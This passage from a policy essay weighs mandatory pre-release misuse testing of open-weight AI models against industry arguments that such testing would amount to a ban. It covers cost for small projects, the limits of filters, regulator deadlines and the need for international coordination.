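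On the other side, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had signed the July 2026 letter on open weights by the time CBS News reported on it. They urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models and argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. Hugging Face's use of open-weight models after its break-in supports that argument.

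The two positions are partly compatible. Requiring a test before release is not a ban, and Amodei, who wants such tests, denies seeking a ban. The largest developers, who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, can afford the tests. A university project such as Apertus would find them harder to afford, so a capability threshold would have to exempt small models.

The main disagreement is over what should happen when a model fails. The developer of a closed model can add filters and try again, but this helps little with an open one. If the test covers modified versions, as a realistic test of misuse should, the developer of a highly capable open model may have no quick way to pass. They would have to keep the weights private or train a new model on filtered data. The signatories therefore have reason to fear that a testing requirement would effectively ban the open release of such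 models.

That does not justify releasing models untested, but it does mean that legislators should decide in advance how much added danger is unacceptable and weigh it against what defenders and businesses would lose. The rule would also need a deadline for the regulator, since an evaluation without one could block a release indefinitely. It would work far better if China adopted a similar rule, because a strict European test would not stop a developer in Beijing from publishing weights that Europeans can download the same day.
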